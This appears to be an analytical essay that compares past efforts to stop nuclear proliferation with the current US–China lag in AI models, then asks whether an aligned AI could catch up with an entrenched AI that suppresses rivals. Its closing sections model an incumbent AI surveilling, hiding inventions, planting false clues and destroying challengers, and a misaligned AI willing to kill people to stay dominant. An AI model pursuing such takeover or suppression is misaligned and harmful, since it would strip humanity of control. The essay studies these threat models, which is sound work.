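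Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) cites diplomats who believe the plant is inside the Isfahan tunnels. The agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains any uranium. Iran says this plant was attacked too, but nobody has been able to check.

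The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of talks. Iran then fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil exports. A ceasefire began on 8 April (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Talks on a final nuclear agreement were due to finish by 17 August but made too little progress.

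The matter remains unsettled at the end of 2026. A joint statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) says that inspectors had no access to any Iranian nuclear site during the reporting period before September. Murphy reports that in the following quarter they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran's top security official has insisted that the enriched uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In December Iran's foreign minister said the country was ready to negotiate or to fight another war.

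The bombing clearly destroyed a great deal of equipment, so it must have caused some delay. The length of the delay depends on what has happened to the uranium and the remaining centrifuges, which the attacks made harder to monitor. The attackers knew more about Iran's programme in May 2025 than they do now. Reduced monitoring is not evidence that Iran is secretly building a bomb, and the IAEA has not said that it is.

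### Nuclear programmes begun, abandoned and completed

Individual cases can't show how often followers succeed, but *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts every country known to have taken an interest in nuclear weapons since the late 1930s. Thirty-one at least explored the possibility, 16 or 17 launched weapons programmes (two summaries of the study differ), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver.

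The ten include the United States, which was the leader. Of the thirty followers that explored the idea, nine (30 percent) ended up with weapons. Those nine make up 56 to 60 percent of the 15 or 16 followers that launched a programme. Most of the followers that didn't get weapons lost interest before making a serious attempt.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American leaders once expected. Knox and Squassoni (2021) recall that in 1963 Kennedy warned of as many as twenty-five new nuclear powers within a decade. His Defense Department predicted eight and expected the rest to stop because of the cost, the lack of military need, or legal and political pressure.

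Outside pressure explains some of this. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a civilian nuclear programme gives a country useful skills but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more painful. Military attacks explain much less because, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, they have been relatively rare. The failure rate therefore doesn't measure how well bombing works.

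A single strike has sometimes been enough to stop a follower. In 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, and Syria never rebuilt it. Syria had bought its technology from abroad and had few experts of its own, and a civil war began four years later. According to the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, limited attacks may halt a programme for a time, but a country that already has advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder and in greater secrecy. Absorptive capacity thus seems to matter for surviving an attack as well as for learning from a leader.

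### Followers that left no trace

Bleek's count is more useful than a list of nuclear powers because it includes countries that gave up. But it can include only recorded attempts, and a follower stopped early may leave few records.

If leaders stop some followers so early that no record survives, the recorded cases will overstate how often followers succeed. Suppose twenty followers try to match a leader. The leader stops ten before they leave any record, and seven of the other ten succeed. The success rate among recorded cases is 70 percent, but the true rate is 35 percent. This problem is probably small for nuclear weapons, which require large plants and have attracted intense scrutiny. It could be serious for older cases. If British gunboats had arrived in Egypt in 1815, before most of the factories existed, few people would now think of Egypt as a failed latecomer.

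Leaders also keep their efforts to stop followers secret. The recollection of Kennedy's remark about an anonymous aircraft stayed classified until 1994, thirty years after the interview. Other governments have presumably considered attacks and dropped them without leaving a public record, and successful sabotage can look like an accident or bad engineering.

The countries that leaders bombed also differed from those they left alone. Iraq, Syria and Iran were bombed when they had no nuclear weapons and could not seriously threaten the attackers' survival. The Soviet Union and China, which were left alone, were much larger and could have struck back hard against American allies. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if leaders had attacked the followers that succeeded.

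### Temporary delay and lasting control

The cases differ most in how much the leader left untouched.

| Case | Delay | What the leader could not control | Main cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| British bans | Unknown, probably modest | Skilled workers and smugglers | Lost sales of machinery |
| Egypt, 1838–1842 | Decades, partly for internal reasons | Egypt's internal government | A naval campaign |
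| China, 1964 | Four or five years expected, but no attack | Hidden plants and trained scientists | Possible war and diplomatic isolation |
| Iraq, 1981 | Disputed | Scientists, money and industry | Diplomatic criticism |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Programme ended | Scientists' knowledge | War, then years of sanctions and inspections |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Unknown | Enriched uranium and probably some centrifuges | Iranian attacks and disrupted shipping |

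Partial denial mostly just delayed followers. This fits the illustrative model of suppression based on Nelson and Phelps, in which only repeated destruction keeps a follower from catching up. Robert Johnson's estimate implies that the United States would have had to attack China every four or five years, each time against deeper bunkers and better defences.

Sustained physical control did stop Iraq. It worked better than bombing largely because inspectors could enter buildings, question scientists and count equipment, so the coalition learned what there was to destroy. An air strike tends to leave the attacker knowing less, because it gives the follower a strong reason to hide what is left. The Allies also had this kind of control when they occupied Germany and Japan after 1945, and neither country has built a nuclear weapon since. But both later came under American protection, so they had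 less need of one.

The three cases suggest that suppression can last if the leader has access to the follower's territory and keeps committing resources to it. They are not much evidence for a general rule, though, and in all of them the leader had to defeat the follower in war first.

In several cases, the leader was held back more by the consequences it was willing to accept than by what it was able to do. The United States could certainly have destroyed China's known nuclear plants with nuclear weapons in 1964, and probably could have in 1969 too. Its officials considered the likely consequences and decided that they could tolerate a Chinese bomb.

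## How far behind the followers in AI are

The United States is now trying to slow China's progress in AI, though by restricting chip sales, not by force. The leaders are a few American companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the closest followers are Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

In 2026, most outside estimates put the followers four to eight months behind the best released American models. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the parameters (the numbers set in training) and run the model. The best American models are closed, so customers can use them only through services the developer controls. Comparisons of open with closed models therefore cover many of the same systems as comparisons of Chinese with American ones.

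### How researchers calculate the lag

The simplest method counts the time between the release of a follower's model and the first date a leader's model scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to an index of several benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind by this method and 9 points below Claude Fable 5.

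This method ignores how long the follower then takes to release something better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accounts for this wait by averaging the lag across every day. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Both of those models came out in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it was released. The lag then grew by a day every day until someone released a better open model.

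To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch also recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treats an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model does better in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. By this rule, open models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. If the open model had to have the higher score, the average would be six months. Uncertain scores make followers look closer under the 5 percent rule because a follower only has to avoid being clearly worse.

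The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, treats models like students taking an exam. CAISI (2026) estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, using the formula

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 has a 90 percent chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro has about a 39 percent chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

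In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks. It was almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

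| Estimate by | Followers | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open models, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
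| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The last two rows don't show that the gap in hacking has widened again, because the tests were different.

For hacking, the time lag probably matters more than the level gap, since a model only has to be good enough to break in. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports, for example, that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 built working attacks, at about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

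### Why the estimates disagree

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On the ones that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with American models only two months older. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and kept some of them private, found the eight-month lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch says the developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to do well on public tests.

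Some benchmarks have also become too easy to separate the best models. These are CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models, as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
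| Attacking a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as the American models on PortBench, though it would appear to have caught up if judged only by its mathematics scores.

Reports of near parity therefore need careful interpretation. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index. This is a gap in performance level, and a small one is compatible with a lag of several months. The debate resumed in July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12. That is impressive, but DeepSeek's results show how much better a model can look when its developer chooses the benchmarks.

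### How the followers keep up

The lag is surprisingly small given how much less computing power the followers have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Followers can partly make up for having less computing power by copying published research, hiring experienced staff, building on one another's open models and learning directly from the leaders' models.

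Published research can spread quickly, even when the leader leaves out important details. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several companies built "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. DeepSeek's version, R1, took perhaps a tenth as much computation as OpenAI's, though the figure for OpenAI's model is a guess. It helped the followers to know that the work could be done, as it had with the atomic bomb.

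Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still have to train its own model, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so the leaders' work hasn't freed them from doing their own research.

Hiring probably favours the leaders. Researchers move in both directions, but early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

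Open models let followers share the work of improving AI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US commission on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Luong argues that this openness helps Chinese companies innovate close to the frontier despite a shortage of computing power. Nobody seems to have measured how much of their catching up is due to openness, and the leaders can study open models too.

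### Distillation

Epoch considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how companies with little computing power keep up. The follower sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Its model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without the cost of developing them from scratch.

To test distillation, DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on the outputs of R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8 percent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3 percent. On GPQA's science questions it scored 49.1 percent, far below R1's 71.5 percent. Distillation is much better at transferring some abilities than others, so a follower that cares about only one narrow ability can save the most.

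Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower do several times more with its computing power across a broad range of abilities. If the true figure were three, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would shrink to about threefold. But distillation can't make a follower's model better than the one it copies, and reasoning models still need a lot of training by trial and error.

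A follower doesn't need much data to distill a model, which means training on its outputs. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distill R1, and Epoch reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. By November 2026, American AI companies were trying to block distillation, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*.

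Wei Dai argued that a company could sell the use of an invention while keeping its workings secret. This argument is weaker for AI because rivals can use a model's answers to train their own, so selling access gives away part of the lead. A leader can avoid this by keeping its best models to itself or offering them only to chosen customers, but it then loses sales.

### American chip export controls

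The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, responded with slightly weaker chips that it could still sell there, and the government tightened the limits a year later.

Since then the policy has reversed several times. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the new limits, and in July it agreed to let them resume. The commerce secretary said this was necessary to get China to resume shipments of important industrial materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. So the follower could also put pressure on the leader. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. The Council on Foreign Relations opposes such sales in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calculating that three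 million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when licences are available. Parekh writes that in November 2026 Washington moved against two other sources of supply: smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

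### The gap in computing power

Researchers compare computing capacity in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The measure is convenient but leaves out some factors that affect performance, such as the speed of the connections between chips.

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has had the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips since August 2026 and projects that this will reach 141,000 by early 2028.

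In August 2024, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's data had 80,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger is about two years behind. The largest had passed 141,000 by February 2025, so by early 2028 Horinger would be at least three years behind. Another Chinese site may be larger, but it would have to be several times larger to reduce the lag to the few months that separate the models.

Chinese companies can train good models partly because they also use data centres abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign capacity that China uses remotely at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or twelve times Horinger's capacity. It could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027 if the United States doesn't cut off access. The chip controls, like the British machinery bans, have restricted followers' imports of technology more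 than their use of it.

### Whether the controls slow China down or help Huawei

Supporters of export controls point to the shortage of chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and think the controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's estimate, since a hundredfold increase would give Huawei about four times Nvidia's present output.

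The shortage also affects the companies that make models. DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed the training of an earlier model, according to SemiAnalysis. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Critics reply that the controls have given Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe how DeepSeek, unable to buy the computing power it needs, has helped write software for Huawei's chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek already runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for a substantial share of its customers' requests. But DeepSeek hasn't abandoned American hardware, since its software also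 supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Training a new model is harder than running a finished one, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to be used for training too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese companies are closer to doing without American chips than DeepSeek's example suggests.

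Both sides could be right about different periods. Export controls deprive Chinese AI companies of better chips today, but they may also be protecting Huawei as the Napoleonic blockade protected French cotton spinners. Huawei's biggest shortage in 2026 is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in memory supply to fall from 73 times to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times to nine times, which would cancel much of Huawei's gain.

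The lag between models doesn't show whether export controls have slowed China. Epoch's series begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier period to compare with. A roughly steady lag since then could mean that the controls have had little effect, or that without them China would have caught up.

### Unreleased models and unmolested followers

These measurements compare released models, and the leading companies don't always release their best ones. If a leader's internal model is four months ahead of its public one and a follower releases everything immediately, a six-month lag between their public models means the follower is actually ten months behind. Followers may also hold models back, but a company trying to win users with open models has less reason to wait.

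A more powerful internal model could also speed up the leader's research, and this feedback drives the widest gaps in the RAND model. Epoch thinks this could widen the gap in the next few years even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. The lags measured so far come mostly from a period when AI did much less of the research.

The followers have also had a lot of freedom. Their researchers can publish, change jobs and study the leaders' products, and their companies can raise money openly. Z.ai sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion. China also has its own energy, factories and armed forces. The export controls may slow its progress, but they don't destroy anything it has already built.

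## Whether a challenger could catch up with an AI that suppresses rivals

The followers in today's AI race stay within months of the leaders, but the leaders mostly leave them alone. An aligned AI trying to catch up with an entrenched one couldn't count on that. It might still hope to win by waiting, on the theory that the incumbent will eventually run out of things to invent. That hope depends on four claims:

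1. Knowledge spreads, or someone else can rediscover it.
2. The frontier slows down near a technology ceiling.
3. The challenger survives long enough to reach the ceiling too.
4. Equal technology is enough to dislodge the incumbent.

The argument requires all four claims to be true. If each had a 70 percent chance, independently of the others, the argument would have a 24 percent chance. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the claims about knowledge and the ceiling are fairly plausible, while those about survival and equal technology are much weaker.

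### Rediscovery and the technology ceiling

People often make the same discovery separately. In the early 1970s, cryptographers at a British intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. They kept it secret, and academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. KatjaGrace quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI for nine years and never saw one reasonable overall system design do hugely better than another. In his experience, getting many details right mattered more. If so, a challenger would have a lot of details to work out, but it wouldn't be missing one crucial secret. But Hanson's experience dates from well before modern AI.

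Secrets can also last a long time. Chinese silk producers kept theirs for more than two thousand years, and revealing it was punishable by death. The academics who reinvented public-key cryptography were free to work on whatever they liked. A challenger can rediscover what the incumbent knows only if it can keep doing research, so the claim about rediscovery partly depends on the claim about survival.

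If there is a ceiling, a period of much faster progress may come first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If past trends continue, the research effort of AI systems will grow about 25-fold a year: 2.5-fold from additional computing power and tenfold from running models more efficiently. Once AI systems did as much research as humans, total effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has. According to the paper, the speed-up will probably be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance much faster than particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments.

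It also estimates that the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as the supply of electricity. Those limits apply to only one way of improving AI, so they are little help in estimating how far technology in general can advance.

Fast progress would shorten the challenger's wait for technology to reach its ceiling. If the ceiling is 500 years away at today's pace, a tenfold speed-up would bring it to 50. But the incumbent's advantage would be greatest during that period, when each year of lag would mean the largest gap in technology. Kokotajlo's correction, that widely shared progress shortens leads measured in time, would help the challenger little because an entrenched AI would have no reason to share. The last technologies before the ceiling might also need enormous equipment, so a challenger could know how to build everything the incumbent has and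 still lack the resources to do so.

### Surviving until the ceiling

Waiting is dangerous if the incumbent keeps looking. Suppose it has a fixed chance each year of finding the challenger and destroying it.

| Yearly chance that the incumbent destroys the challenger | Survives 5 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | Almost never |

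These rates are invented, but they show that a challenger must either have a short wait or be very hard to find. Having several challengers would improve the odds. If twenty each had an independent 8 percent chance of lasting fifty years, the chance that at least one lasted would be about 81 percent. Their chances probably wouldn't be independent, though, because finding one would help the incumbent find the rest.

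The risk is also likely to grow, because a project that is catching up needs more computers, energy and materials every year and so becomes easier to notice. The Soviet Union could hide an enormous bomb programme because it controlled a vast territory that American intelligence could barely observe.

### When technology is equal

Even if the challenger reaches the technological ceiling, the incumbent may still own nearly everything. With the same technology, both sides can expand at about the same rate, so a 99-to-1 advantage in factories and energy doesn't shrink. Once no unclaimed land or energy is left, the challenger can grow only at the incumbent's expense.

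The outcome of a fight between the incumbent AI and a challenger depends on how much equipment an attacker loses for each unit it destroys. Suppose the incumbent has 99 units of equipment and the challenger has 1.

| Units the attacker loses per unit destroyed | Can the incumbent destroy the challenger? | Can the challenger destroy the incumbent? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | No |
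| 200 | No | No |

When attacking takes very few resources, even the small side can ruin the large one. Nuclear weapons came close to this, which is why a few bombs did so much for the Soviet Union. When defence is extremely strong, both sides are safe. Between these extremes, at losses of about 0.01 to 99 units, only the incumbent can destroy its opponent. Equal technology can therefore make a challenger secure, but it is enough to dislodge the incumbent only if attacking takes very few resources, in which case the incumbent may strike first.

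An aligned AI would also have fewer ways to fight. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner would plausibly use it. An AI that cared about people would presumably refuse to win by killing most of them, but a misaligned incumbent might be willing to.

### The case that the first AI stays ahead

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) suggests that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to prevent others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. Bostrom also explains why the resulting singleton could be harder to correct than a bad government is today. A badly run state may lose out to better-run competitors, its people may leave, foreign technology may reach it anyway, and its neighbours may invade or give reformers a model to copy. None of these protections would exist under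 a bad singleton. Bostrom thinks it might even be permanently stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge.

His later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is about how a project could get that far ahead. In Katja Grace's summary of the argument, a leader may find it easier to stay ahead once its lead is large enough, and a lead can become decisive if progress accelerates. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader reaches superintelligence, a rival six months behind is still three months short of the self-improvement stage. Today's best followers are about six months behind the leading American companies' public models.

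Bostrom also expects an AI to have less trouble with loyalty than a human organization. An employee may give secrets to a rival, as Klaus Fuchs did, but the parts of an AI could all share one goal. This is plausible but assumes that the AI can keep its copies and successors loyal. The makers of a misaligned AI failed to give it the goals they intended, and the AI might have the same problem with the systems it builds.

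Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are more pessimistic in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. If the book's title is right, nobody would be left to build a challenger after the first superintelligence. Ethics Unwrapped reports their view that we don't really know how to align such systems. Even if people survived, a second AI made with the same techniques would probably be misaligned too, so building an aligned challenger would require solving alignment as well as catching up.

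In *AGI and Lock-in* (dated October 2022 on Forethought's site), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider how long control could last. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work humans can. Past rulers grew old and died, and their successors wanted different things. The three argue that an institution run by AGI could preserve its goals exactly, by storing many copies and correcting errors. If it could also defend itself, it might pursue those goals for millions of years or longer. But they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up this institution. Their argument is therefore good evidence that dominance could last, but not that a misaligned AI would achieve it.

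### Replies from sceptics

Many sceptics doubt that any single AI would become dominant. The usual objection is that one project would have to out-innovate everyone else combined. Kokotajlo reports that sceptics also think sudden jumps in technology are very rare.

Christiano estimated in KatjaGrace's guide that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make it equivalent to a team with a $10 trillion budget, still a modest fraction of the world economy. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. The largest AI companies have much bigger budgets now, and one that spent $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump to reach the same point. Christiano did allow that if the world suddenly realized AI research was far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's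 resources might find itself with 90 percent.

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that the pioneers of electricity, cars and computers got rich but didn't rule anyone, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. The essay compares AI to stealth bombers, where being two years behind means having somewhat worse equipment. It makes an exception for an AI that improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes enormous overnight. The examples are fair, but none of those pioneers tried to keep the rest of the world from having electricity or cars.

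A different objection is that great power often isn't enough to control people. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, which he counts as failures. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have repeatedly driven off outsiders.

These cases show that weak groups can resist strong ones, but none of the groups caught up with American technology. The Sentinelese are safe because the outside world has little to gain from the island and isn't willing to kill them for it. Mateusz mainly asks whether the United States could impose its values on the world at an acceptable moral cost. He accepts that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilize civilization even if no country could use it that way.

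The objections that pimpale collects are harder to dismiss. Developing a powerful new weapon may take energy and slow physical experiments as well as intelligence. The weapon may also fail the first time it is used, and the victim may be able to hit back. These are good reasons to expect an AI to have difficulty becoming dominant, but they give less reason to expect a later challenger to catch up, because the incumbent will already have overcome those difficulties.

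### The six conditions under an entrenched AI

Of the conditions that help latecomers catch up, proof that a technology is possible is probably the hardest for an incumbent to take away. Hiroshima proved to Soviet leaders that an atomic bomb would work, and OpenAI's first reasoning model proved to its competitors that such models would work. An entrenched AI could hide its newest inventions, but its own rule would prove that very capable AI can exist, and it would have to erase that fact from every record and memory to undo the proof. Its rule would not prove that anyone can build an equally capable AI that is aligned. On that question, the challenger's makers would be more like the physicists of 1941, who had good calculations but no working example.

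Past latecomers got their knowledge from books, imported machines, hired experts and spies. An entrenched AI could close most of these channels, since it would have no need to publish and no employees for a rival to hire away. It would have more trouble suppressing what people already know, because copies of technical books and open-weight AI models are scattered across the world, and a challenger needs only one good set. But the challenger would learn little about whatever the incumbent invented after taking over.

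Absorptive capacity has usually depended on trained people, like the engineers who kept improving Baotou's steelworks after the Soviet experts left. An incumbent could scatter or kill such people, or get so far ahead that nobody else understood its work. But an AI challenger's skills would be stored in files that could be copied exactly, so it could lose a site without losing anything it had learned, as long as an up-to-date copy survived elsewhere.

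Those files are useless without computers, so the challenger's need for material inputs is a more serious weakness. The Soviet Union could make up for poor ore by employing more miners, but the best AI chips come from very few plants, so an incumbent that held those plants would control the supply. That control might not be enough to stop a challenger, mainly because a great many computers already exist and researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computation needed to train a model to a given level has been falling about threefold a year. Five more years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of about 240. But a large, well-funded research field produced that rate. An isolated challenger would probably make slower progress, and the incumbent could apply the same savings to far more machines.

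Many past followers could catch up because human researchers advanced the frontier slowly enough and much of their work became public. An entrenched AI could use most of the world's computing power to advance it and publish nothing. But an AI that saw no threat would have less need for new technology, and it might put off building a more capable successor if it couldn't be sure the successor would keep its goals.

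Freedom from attack is the hardest condition to secure. Past followers had it mostly because those ahead of them chose not to attack. The cost of war, public opinion, fear of retaliation and other priorities held the United States back, though some people wanted to attack anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that the mathematician John von Neumann favoured a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union in 1947, and argues that whoever gets superintelligence first will have a strong incentive to use it at once.

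Few of these restraints would hold back an entrenched AI. It would have no voters to satisfy. It could run enough copies of itself to watch many places at once, and a weak challenger could do little to retaliate. With good enough technology, an attack might also take few resources.

An AI that suppresses rivals would still be limited by what it doesn't know. American analysts misjudged when the Soviet bomb would be ready and which Chinese plant mattered most, and the governments that had ended Iraq's nuclear programme didn't know they had succeeded. A more intelligent incumbent would make better use of its evidence, but it couldn't locate something that had left no trace in its data. How much this protects a challenger depends on how much of the world the incumbent can observe, and an AI in power for decades would have plenty of time to expand what it can observe.

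### Learning from the incumbent's products

AI companies sell access to their models, so today's followers can learn from the leaders' models by distillation. An incumbent that didn't need customers could withhold that access. But if it still needed people to run mines or power stations, it would have to give them machines and instructions, which a challenger could study.

Large buildings, rockets and waste heat are harder to hide. A challenger could see from them which goals were reachable and roughly how much energy each took, so it would waste less effort on dead ends. But a finished object often doesn't reveal how to make it. An engineer in 1800 who found a mobile phone would learn that it was possible to make one, but almost nothing about the factories that made its chips. The untrained steelworkers at Tangshan had similar trouble with their Soviet equipment.

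Stealing the incumbent's program would help a challenger much more. Readers of KatjaGrace's guide discussed why a challenger who had the program couldn't just run it. One answer was that it might run only on hardware the challenger didn't have.

An incumbent could also leave false clues, as Beria feared the Soviet Union's enemies were doing with the atomic bomb. A challenger that was only slightly behind could test the clues and discard the false ones. East German industries near the frontier gained the most from stolen information, probably for a similar reason. A challenger that was far behind might learn little from the incumbent's products except that they were possible.

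### Four situations

A challenger's prospects depend heavily on how much of the world the AI controls.

| Situation | What a challenger could draw on | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| The AI controls the whole world | Whatever the AI overlooks or allows | Iraq under sanctions and inspections, on a much smaller scale |
| The AI controls part of the world, with armed rivals outside | States with their own factories, chips and weapons | The early Cold War |
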